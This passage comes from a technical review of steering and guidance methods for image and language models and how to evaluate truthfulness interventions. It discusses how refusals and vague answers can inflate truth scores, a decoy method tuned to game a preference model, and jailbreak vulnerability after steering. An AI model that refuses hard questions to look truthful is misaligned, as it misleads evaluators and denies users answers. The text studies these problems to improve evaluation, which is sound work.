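| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
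| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Saturation fell on every model. Recall improved a good deal on the first three but hardly at all on Stable Diffusion XL.

The projection explains only some of this. When Sadat and colleagues removed it from the full method on EDM2, saturation rose from 0.33 to 0.37 and FID barely changed. Removing the cap reduced variety more, with recall falling from 0.62 to 0.56, and raised FID from 6.49 to 7.93. A cap limits the strength of guidance, so some of the gain in variety may come from weaker guidance.

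For that reason, comparisons at equal γ don't show whether the curve moved. With EDM2-S, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 2.23 from ordinary guidance at γ = 1.4, far better than 6.49, though this comparison between papers is rough because FID depends on implementation details. When Sadat and colleagues varied γ, their method kept saturation roughly constant, while ordinary guidance increased it. That is useful to anyone who needs strong guidance to make a picture match its prompt, but their main comparison doesn't measure how well pictures match their prompts.

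COBRAS contains a similar projection. At each step it removes the part of its push that is parallel to the activation and keeps the activation's length fixed. Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS does worse without this spherical geometry. Still, keeping the length fixed did not protect other abilities. Ungated COBRAS and SphericalSteer, which both preserve length, scored about 1% on GSM8K, while the constant vector, which doesn't, scored 15.8%. The strengths weren't matched, so this doesn't show that preserving length is harmful. But preserving length may help less in text than in pictures, because most language models rescale their activations before each layer uses them. A change in length alone therefore has little immediate effect in text, whereas in a picture it changes the contrast.

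A developer could instead remove the part of a steering vector that affects a behaviour worth keeping. If v is the steering vector and u is a direction of length one associated with that behaviour, the projected vector is

v − (v · u) × u

For example, projecting v = (3, 4) away from u = (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Adding (3, 0) to an activation doesn't change its position along u at that layer. Later layers can still mix the two directions, and the behaviour may depend on more than one direction, as Li and colleagues found for truth. If v and u point in nearly the same direction, the projection removes most of v. A projection meant to preserve answers from memory would therefore need to be tested directly, including with the kind of irrelevant documents that made the vectors from Goyal and Daumé fail.

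### A different push for each input

By the measure in the image theory, varying the strength from one input to the next makes the trade-off worse. Along the frontier that Metzer and colleagues derived, the strength w is the divergence added per further unit of alignment. If two prompts had different values of w, getting slightly more alignment from the prompt with the lower w and equally less from the other would reduce the total divergence. Using the same w for all prompts therefore reaches a given total alignment with the least divergence.

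For two prompts like the one for dog pictures, guiding one at w = 4 and the other not at all gives a total alignment gain of 0.31 at a divergence of 0.47. Guiding both at about w = 1.4 gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.20. Adaptive strength can help only if it depends on something this measure leaves out, such as whether the model's answer is wrong.

In AdaCAD, the adaptive form of context-aware decoding, Wang and colleagues set the strength α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. This divergence measures how much the two predictions disagree and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. In the World Cup example, it is only 0.09. At that strength, the probability of the right answer, "Three", rises from 50% to 53%, compared with 73% at α = 1, and the probability of "1986" hardly rises.

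Such small adjustments do less harm than a fixed α of 1, but also help less. On Llama-3-8B, the fixed strength raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 85.7% to 40.2%. AdaCAD scored 62.3% on NQ-Swap and 82.5% on TriviaQA, so it kept about half the gain and had 7% of the loss. Applying the fixed strength to a random half of the questions would, on average, give half the gain and half the loss.

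A lower fixed strength might work as well as an adaptive one, though. Under greedy decoding, a correct answer remains the top choice until α is large enough to displace it, so the damage could begin at a higher α than the benefit. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on question answering at only α = 1. This doesn't show whether measuring disagreement improved the trade-off between benefit and damage or AdaCAD just steered less strongly.

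When the predictions with and without the document agree, AdaCAD's α is near zero. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) explains that this gives almost ordinary decoding with the document still in the prompt, so AdaCAD can't reduce a bad document's influence. *CoCoA* (2025) incorrectly describes AdaCAD as falling back on the model's memory in this case. The CoCoA method combines three signals to try to avoid relying too much on either the document or the model's memory: a different divergence measure, the change in uncertainty when the document is added, and how clearly the prediction with the document favours one token.

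Steering methods can vary the direction as well as the strength. IDEEA, whose refusal rates appeared earlier, chooses among several directions for each attention head. Wang and colleagues, the group behind IDEEA, build and use them as follows:

1. Record the head's activations for truthful and untruthful answers, and sort each kind into the same number of clusters, between two and six.
2. Pair every untruthful cluster with one truthful cluster. Each pair defines a direction, from the centre of the first to the centre of the second.
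3. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions are most alike, measured by average cosine similarity.
4. During generation, compare the current activation with the stored clusters or directions, and steer along the best match.

Suppose untruthful answers cluster around (0, 0) and (0, 10), and truthful ones around (4, 0) and (0, 14). Pairing (0, 0) with (4, 0) and (0, 10) with (0, 14) gives the directions (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles. The other pairing gives nearly opposite directions, so IDEEA rejects it. The ordinary difference of means is (2, 2), which would move an answer at (0, 0) to (2, 2), outside both truthful clusters. IDEEA can move it to (4, 0). This addresses the failure Braun described, in which no single direction captures the behaviour.

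IDEEA has two rules for the last step. One uses the direction belonging to the nearest cluster. The other picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the current activation, in order to preserve its meaning. The table shows the second rule's results on TruthfulQA, as the percentage of answers that were both true and informative:

| | No steering | ITI | Spectral editing | IDEEA |
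|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

IDEEA was the only method in this table that beat the unsteered model on all six. Wang and colleagues say it roughly doubles the gain of the best competitor, spectral editing. That is true of the average percentage increase, but the large increase on the smallest Gemma model dominates that average. In percentage points, the average gain is 15 for IDEEA and 11 for spectral editing.

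The informativeness and refusal figures show that IDEEA often avoids one side effect of ITI, but the experiments include no test of general knowledge or fluency. COBRAS also did well on TruthfulQA, but it looked worse when Dalili and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems. The two methods also differ in which part of the push they keep. COBRAS removes the part parallel to the activation, while IDEEA's second rule favours directions that are mostly parallel to it. Both choices could be right, because the methods steer different parts of the network. But neither is supported by an experiment that applies the parallel part and the remainder separately, as Sadat and colleagues did for images.

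### Adding without subtracting

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, avoid the subtraction that lets contrastive methods promote rare wrong tokens. (This is not the Zhang who tested the photographs from blind people.) They borrowed the idea from watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly favouring certain tokens. Their method adds a boost to the logit of every token that appears in the source document, and it comes in three versions:

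- The static version adds the same amount δ every time.
- The context-aware version adds δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × J, where J is the same divergence that AdaCAD uses.
- The token-aware version multiplies that amount by each token's relevance, a weighted sum of the attention the model pays to it (60%) and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the source (40%).

The World Cup example shows that a boost can cause the same shifted error without any subtraction. The document lists the years but doesn't contain the word "Three", which is the right answer, so the static version boosts "1986" but not "Three". At δ = 3, "1986" rises from 4% to 46% and "Three" falls from 50% to 28%. The method works better for answers that a model can copy from the document than for answers it has to work out.

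Zhang and colleagues compared the token-aware version with two contrastive methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the accuracies:

| | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Token-aware boosting | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting worked best when the document matched the model's memory and worst when the two conflicted, which is when a user most needs the model to follow the document. Boosting the document's tokens apparently wasn't enough to overcome a strong memory.

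Their main tables leave out plain decoding, so readers can't tell whether boosting did any damage. The AdaCAD results are also odd, because AdaCAD trails context-aware decoding by 18 points on agreeing passages here but led it by 22 in its developers' own test with a larger Llama model. Differences in models and sampling may explain some of the discrepancy.

Fluency was the side effect tested most directly. Human raters gave token-aware boosting 4.18 out of 5, against 4.15 for context-aware decoding and 4.21 for AdaCAD, but they didn't rate plain decoding. Overly large boosts made summaries worse. The token-aware version also depends heavily on its similarity term. Without it, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 35.8 to 4.5.

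Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *CAAD*, did compare an additive method with greedy decoding. They took truthful answers to 100 questions, cut them into overlapping eight-token pieces, and stored the logits the model produced after each piece. During generation, CAAD finds the ten stored pieces most similar to the latest text, averages their logits, and adds half the result to the model's own. These are the results on 417 other TruthfulQA questions:

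| | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% → 58.3% | 73.4% → 73.0% | 38.9% → 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% → 67.0% | 95.7% → 88.5% | 57.6% → 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7% → 76.1% | 93.0% → 96.2% | 67.6% → 73.2% |

The 14B model improved on both measures, which weakening an existing method can't achieve. The 7B model lost seven points of informativeness, so avoiding subtraction doesn't prevent a model from saying less. Nguyen and colleagues also tested CAAD on WikiQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, using stored answers from that set. The share of true answers changed by less than one point on all three models.

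## How should a truthfulness intervention be evaluated?

Researchers who compare image guidance methods rely heavily on preference models, which are networks trained to predict which of two pictures people would choose. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that most of these models give higher scores to strongly guided pictures. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" in Stable Diffusion XL, the HPS v2 model's score rose from 31.5 to 32.6 as the guidance strength γ went from 5.5 to 20, even though guidance that strong damages the picture. Colour explains part of the bias. When the researchers varied only the saturation of 20 real photographs, the HPS v2 score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them.

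A new method can look like an improvement when it is mostly ordinary guidance at a higher strength. Truthfulness tests have the same weakness, because vaguer answers raise the truth score on TruthfulQA.

### Matching the strength

To separate the two effects, the researchers computed an effective guidance strength for each method. Let u be the network's noise estimate without the prompt, v its estimate with the prompt, and Δ = v − u. Ordinary guidance outputs u + γΔ. Another method outputs some other estimate m, which splits into a part along Δ and a remainder at right angles to it:

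m = u + γₑ × Δ + remainder

γₑ = [(m − u) · Δ] / (Δ · Δ)

The effective strength is the average of γₑ over all steps. Suppose u = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1), so Δ = (2, 0), and a new method outputs (17, 4). Then γₑ = (16 × 2) / 4 = 8. Ordinary guidance at γ = 8 would give (17, 1), so the new method adds only 3 to the second component. If the developers compared their method with ordinary guidance at γ = 5.5, part of any gain would come from the extra strength.

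The researchers generated pictures with eight methods and counted how often each method's picture scored higher than one from ordinary guidance, first at the usual γ of 5.5 and then at the matching effective strength. These results are for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts. The average covers five automatic scores, including HPS v2, and 50% means no advantage.

| Method | Effective strength | HPS v2 wins, usual strength | HPS v2 wins, matched | Average wins, usual strength | Average wins, matched |
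|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| Self-attention guidance | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Perturbed-attention guidance | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| Smoothed energy guidance | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| Transcendent diffusion guidance | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| Adaptive projected guidance | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

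Only Z-Sampling kept a clear lead on average. The claim in the paper's summary that every method suffers severely is overstated, since three of the eight lost three points or less on average. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, some methods did slightly better at matched strength.

The researchers built transcendent diffusion guidance as a decoy to exploit the bias. They blanked out half of the prompt's tokens at random to get a weaker prediction, and tuned the settings for wins on HPS v2. The decoy beat ordinary guidance comfortably until they matched the strength of the two methods. Decoys are a good way to check a test, because a test that a worthless method can pass is not measuring what it should. Yin and colleagues used two sham methods to check POPE, which uses yes/no questions, in the same way.

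The bias can also hide a real improvement. Adaptive projected guidance, the remedy for oversaturation described in the previous section, won only 18% of its HPS v2 comparisons, probably because its colours are more natural.

Matching the strength doesn't make the scores trustworthy. Z-Sampling scored best, but its pictures for 30,000 captions had an FID of 17.3, against 14.2 for ordinary guidance at the same effective strength, which means they were further from real photographs. Averaging over steps also ignores timing, which matters because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance in the early steps causes most of the harm.

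### Comparing whole curves

The same projection could work for contrastive text methods, with logits in place of noise estimates. Activation steering has no pair of predictions to project onto, so its strength can be matched by how far it moves the model's next-token predictions, measured by the KL divergence from the unguided model.

A simpler approach is to run every method at several strengths and plot the share of right answers against the share of wrong ones. Single points are misleading because the trade-off worsens with each further gain in alignment, as Metzer and colleagues proved for images. A method run at low strength therefore seems to offer a better trade-off than one run at high strength, even if both lie on the same curve.

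A new method has to outperform random mixtures of an older method's settings as well as each setting alone. Suppose the older method gets 64% of questions right and 24% wrong at one strength, and 60% right and 16% wrong at a higher one. A new method gets 62% right and 21% wrong. Neither older setting beats it on both counts, but tossing a coin for each question to choose between them would get 62% right and only 20% wrong on average.

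Researchers should choose the steering strength on one set of questions and report results on another. If ten settings have no real effect and their scores vary independently around the baseline with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will, on average, score about three points above the baseline.

Testing a wide range of settings can also make a negative result more convincing. Sun trained 43 versions of the learned adapter, varying ten design choices such as the learning rate and the amount of data. Their final training losses ranged from 1.21 to 2.81, but their TruthfulQA scores all fell within four points of one another. The adapter's failure is therefore unlikely to be due to a poor choice of settings.

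### Cheap controls

Each control in this table changes the output without adding information about which answer is true. If an intervention does no better than a control, its gain may come from the same effect.

| Control | Source of gains that it tests for |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Less randomness than sampling |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | Mild sharpening of the probabilities |
| A constant added to "yes", to a refusal or to the end-of-text token | A general lean toward one answer, or shorter answers |
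| Random changes of the same size | Any disturbance at all |
| A prompt telling the model to decline when unsure | General caution |

On questions about images, a constant and matched noise both did better than visual contrastive decoding. Text methods rarely face either control.

The random changes have to affect the predictions as much as the intervention does. In the ITI experiments, a random direction was too weak a control because it changed the predictions far less than the truthful direction did at the same nominal strength. Where a test allows it, researchers can also measure the correction directly, as Chen and colleagues did with their margin between true and false objects.

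Temperature is easy to change, and changing it can account for a gain as small as the adapter's. On Sun's sample of 100 questions, the adapter gained one point, while sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gained two. Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability (here 50%), also gained two. On all 817 questions, the temperature gain was one point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +3.5, so there may be no real gain.

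An evaluation should also compare how much computation each method needs. Most contrastive methods compute a second prediction for every token, which can nearly double the work. A developer could instead use that extra computation to have the model reason before answering, which helped much more than the adapter did in Sun's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Judges and margins of error

Sun turned the six controls described earlier into a checklist for anyone who reports a gain in truthfulness. It sets minimums for some of them: judges from two model families, two versions of the judges' instructions, 1,000 resamples for the confidence intervals and three random seeds. The checklist also includes reporting how much the training data overlaps with the test and how well the judges agree.

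The results for the adapter show why one judge isn't enough. Each score is the percentage of the same 100 questions with a true and informative answer:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default instructions | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The first two differences could be due to chance, given a sample of 100 questions. The third is too large to be chance, so the two judges must be applying different standards. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, and without human ratings we can't tell which judge is more accurate.

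A judge's mistakes distort an evaluation most when the intervention changes the judge's error rate. Suppose 70% of answers are true both with and without steering, and the judge passes 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones. It reports a truth score of 69.5% without steering. If steering makes the false answers vaguer, so that the judge now passes 25% of them, it reports 74%. The apparent gain of 4.5 points comes entirely from judging errors. A human check therefore has to cover answers from both the steered and unsteered model.

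For the intervals, Sun used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 817 questions at random from the 817 with replacement and recomputes the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A formula gives nearly the same answer. If the intervention wins on W questions and loses on L out of N, the difference is (W − L) / N and the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(W + L − (W − L)² / N) / N

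For the adapter's 72 wins and 88 losses on 817 questions, the formula gives a margin of 3.0 points, which matches Sun's bootstrap interval. Questions whose verdict stays the same don't count toward W or L, so comparing the two versions question by question is more precise than comparing two averages.

The same formula gives the number of questions a test needs. If an intervention changes about a fifth of the verdicts, as the adapter did, a test needs about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of five points. For a gain of two points, it needs about 3,800, nearly five times as many as TruthfulQA has.

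Repeating a run measures only the model's own randomness, so it doesn't solve this problem. Under greedy decoding, the repeats should all give nearly the same answers, but a different set of questions could still give a different result.

Sun's checklist also includes reporting separate results for answers that aren't refusals. These results can make an intervention look better than it is if it refuses the hard questions. As with the biographies, the fair comparison uses only the questions that both versions answered.

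### A thousand questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 factual questions with and without an intervention and marks each answer right, wrong or missing. This invented table shows what happened to each group:

| Without the intervention | Right with it | Wrong with it | Unanswered with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 520 | 40 | 40 | 600 |
| Wrong | 60 | 130 | 110 | 300 |
| Unanswered | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
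| Total | 590 | 180 | 230 | 1,000 |

If every answer counts as informative and every refusal as true but uninformative, the usual scores come out like this:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not false (the truth score) | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Informative | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Truth × informativeness | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| Right | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Right, among the questions each version answered | 66.7% | 76.6% |
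| Right, among the 750 questions both versions answered | 74.7% | 77.3% |

A paper that gave only the truth score could report a 12-point gain without showing that most of it came from refusals. The intervention turned 110 wrong answers into refusals and 10 refusals into wrong answers, for a net gain of 10 points. It also corrected 60 wrong answers and made 40 right answers wrong, which added the other two points.

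Accuracy among answered questions appears to rise by almost ten points, but it rises by less than three on the questions that both versions answered. The product of truth and informativeness hardly changes, so it doesn't show the large drop in wrong answers or the rise in refusals. The share of right answers falls by one point, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the researcher can't be sure that it fell at all. The 12-point fall in wrong answers is well established, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

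None of these scores shows that 40 right answers became wrong and another 40 disappeared. Readers can see that only if the researcher publishes the first table, which requires no extra runs of the model.

### Putting a price on errors and refusals

Whether the intervention is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, each wrong answer costs λ points and each refusal earns nothing. The total goes from 600 − 300λ to 590 − 180λ, so the intervention changes it by

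−10 + 120λ

The intervention raises the total score when λ is greater than 1/12. Among the scores of this kind that most people would use, it lowers only ordinary accuracy, which sets λ to zero. At λ = 1, the total rises from 300 to 410. At λ = 3, it rises from −300 to 50, so the model goes from doing more harm than good to being slightly useful.

The net 20 corrections contribute 20 × (1 + λ), which is always positive. The changes that involve refusals contribute 100λ − 30, which is positive only if λ is above 0.3. For a trivia game with λ = 0.2, the intervention helps overall, but its extra refusals reduce the benefit.

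The value of λ also determines when a model should answer. If its answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ × (1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at λ = 1 and 75% at λ = 3. A tester who scores with λ = 3 should tell the model that value, or the score will partly measure how well the model guesses it.

Refusals may also warrant a penalty, for example when a support assistant passes every unanswered question to a person. If each refusal subtracts μ points, the 130 extra refusals subtract 130μ. With λ = 0.5, the intervention gains 50 points before this penalty, so it lowers the total score once μ exceeds about 0.38.

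A simpler way to get more refusals is to have the unmodified model decline whenever its confidence is below a threshold. If a threshold removed 130 answers, of which 120 were wrong, the totals would be 590 right, 180 wrong and 230 unanswered, the same as with the intervention. Few confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones that well. But if the available score comes close, the intervention adds little, so any test where refusals increase should include this control.

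*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a large test, already scores refusals separately. An automated question writer drew on authoritative sources to produce its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the answers into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. The researchers chose this grader from several candidates because it agreed best with human grading.

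Their main score, the Omniscience Index, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, multiplied by 100. This is the scheme above with λ = 1, and in the invented example the index rises from 30 to 41. They point out that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to refusing everything, and even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. But someone tuning the strength of an intervention could accidentally produce a model that refuses every question, so the share of questions attempted should appear next to the index.

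They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right:

wrong / (partly right + wrong + not attempted)

In the example, the hallucination rate falls from 75% to 44%. Some of the strongest models still have high rates. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in factual accuracy but has a hallucination rate of 59%.

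The hallucination rate can mislead on its own because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose the unmodified model in the example answered 50 of its 100 refused questions correctly and changed nothing else. It would be more useful and make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 86%. If it instead refused 100 questions it had answered correctly, the rate would fall to 60%. A lower rate is an improvement only if accuracy holds up, as it did when Artificial Analysis (2026) found a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

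Combining the two figures sets a penalty for wrong answers, sometimes an unexpected one. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 8% in its general index of model ability, and "non-hallucination" a weight of 4%. Suppose non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate. Then, for the unmodified model in the example, turning one wrong answer into a refusal would add about 20 times as much to the index as turning one refusal into a right answer, even though accuracy has twice the weight. Evaluators can avoid this problem by stating λ or showing results for several values of it.

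### Related abilities and misleading inputs

The table's 1,000 questions test only the behaviour that the intervention is meant to improve. A full evaluation needs at least one test for each of the three categories that Goyal and Daumé distinguish: unrelated abilities, closely related behaviour, and related behaviour under adversarial conditions. Sun's checklist has no item for any of them.

An evaluation of a truthfulness method can use general knowledge and mathematics tests to check unrelated abilities. It can also test a closely related behaviour, how the model uses documents. A researcher can ask each question with no document, with a correct one, with one that contains a newer fact and with an irrelevant one. The correct response differs among these versions, so a method that only makes the model rely more, or less, on documents can't do well on all of them.

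Evaluations should test misleading inputs separately, because a steered model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on misleading ones. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models still refused most harmful ones but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. For truthfulness, the equivalent of a jailbreak might be a question with a false premise or a user who insists on a wrong answer.

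Tests for side effects should use the same steering strength as the main truthfulness result. Otherwise, a paper could report a gain in truthfulness at a high strength and preserved mathematical ability at a low one.

### What the testing costs

A full version of this protocol is large but manageable. Suppose a researcher runs the new method, an older method, a constant shift and matched noise at five strengths each, adds one greedy decoding run, and samples at two temperatures with three seeds each. That makes 27 runs. With 1,000 questions, the runs produce 27,000 answers, and judging each answer with three combinations of judge and instructions produces 81,000 verdicts. For a small open model and short answers, generating the answers probably takes less than a day on one graphics card. Running the judges adds to the cost, but human checking and writing good questions cost more.

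Very large models, and models that reason at length before answering, are much more expensive to run. Jackson and colleagues report the cost of running each model, including its reasoning tokens, next to its score. Reporting cost in evaluations of truthfulness interventions would also help, by showing how much an intervention adds to the cost of each answer.

A minimal evaluation could keep five runs on the same 1,000 questions: greedy decoding without the method, the method at three strengths, and whichever control best fits the suspected side effect. If refusals increase, that control is the confidence threshold. With greedy decoding in every run, the researcher can skip the repeated seeds. One automatic judge is enough if people read the pairs of answers on which its verdict changed. For Sun's adapter, that would have meant reading 160 pairs, or about eight hours at three minutes each.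 The readers should also check a sample of the unchanged pairs, in case the judge made the same mistake twice.

Tests for side effects can be small because the damage is often large. Fifty problems would have been enough to reveal the damage when steering cut a model's accuracy in mathematics from 49% to 1%. A few hundred questions with irrelevant documents would have shown the losses of 20 points or more that Goyal and Daumé found. Tests this small would miss a loss of two or three points. Missing it may be acceptable in a first test, but not before a model answers questions about medicines.

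Even the smallest test should include the table of changed answers and the margins of error, because they take almost no extra work. The main drawback of a minimal test is that it can't confirm small gains. If an intervention changes a fifth of the verdicts, reliably detecting an improvement of one percentage point takes about 15,000 questions.
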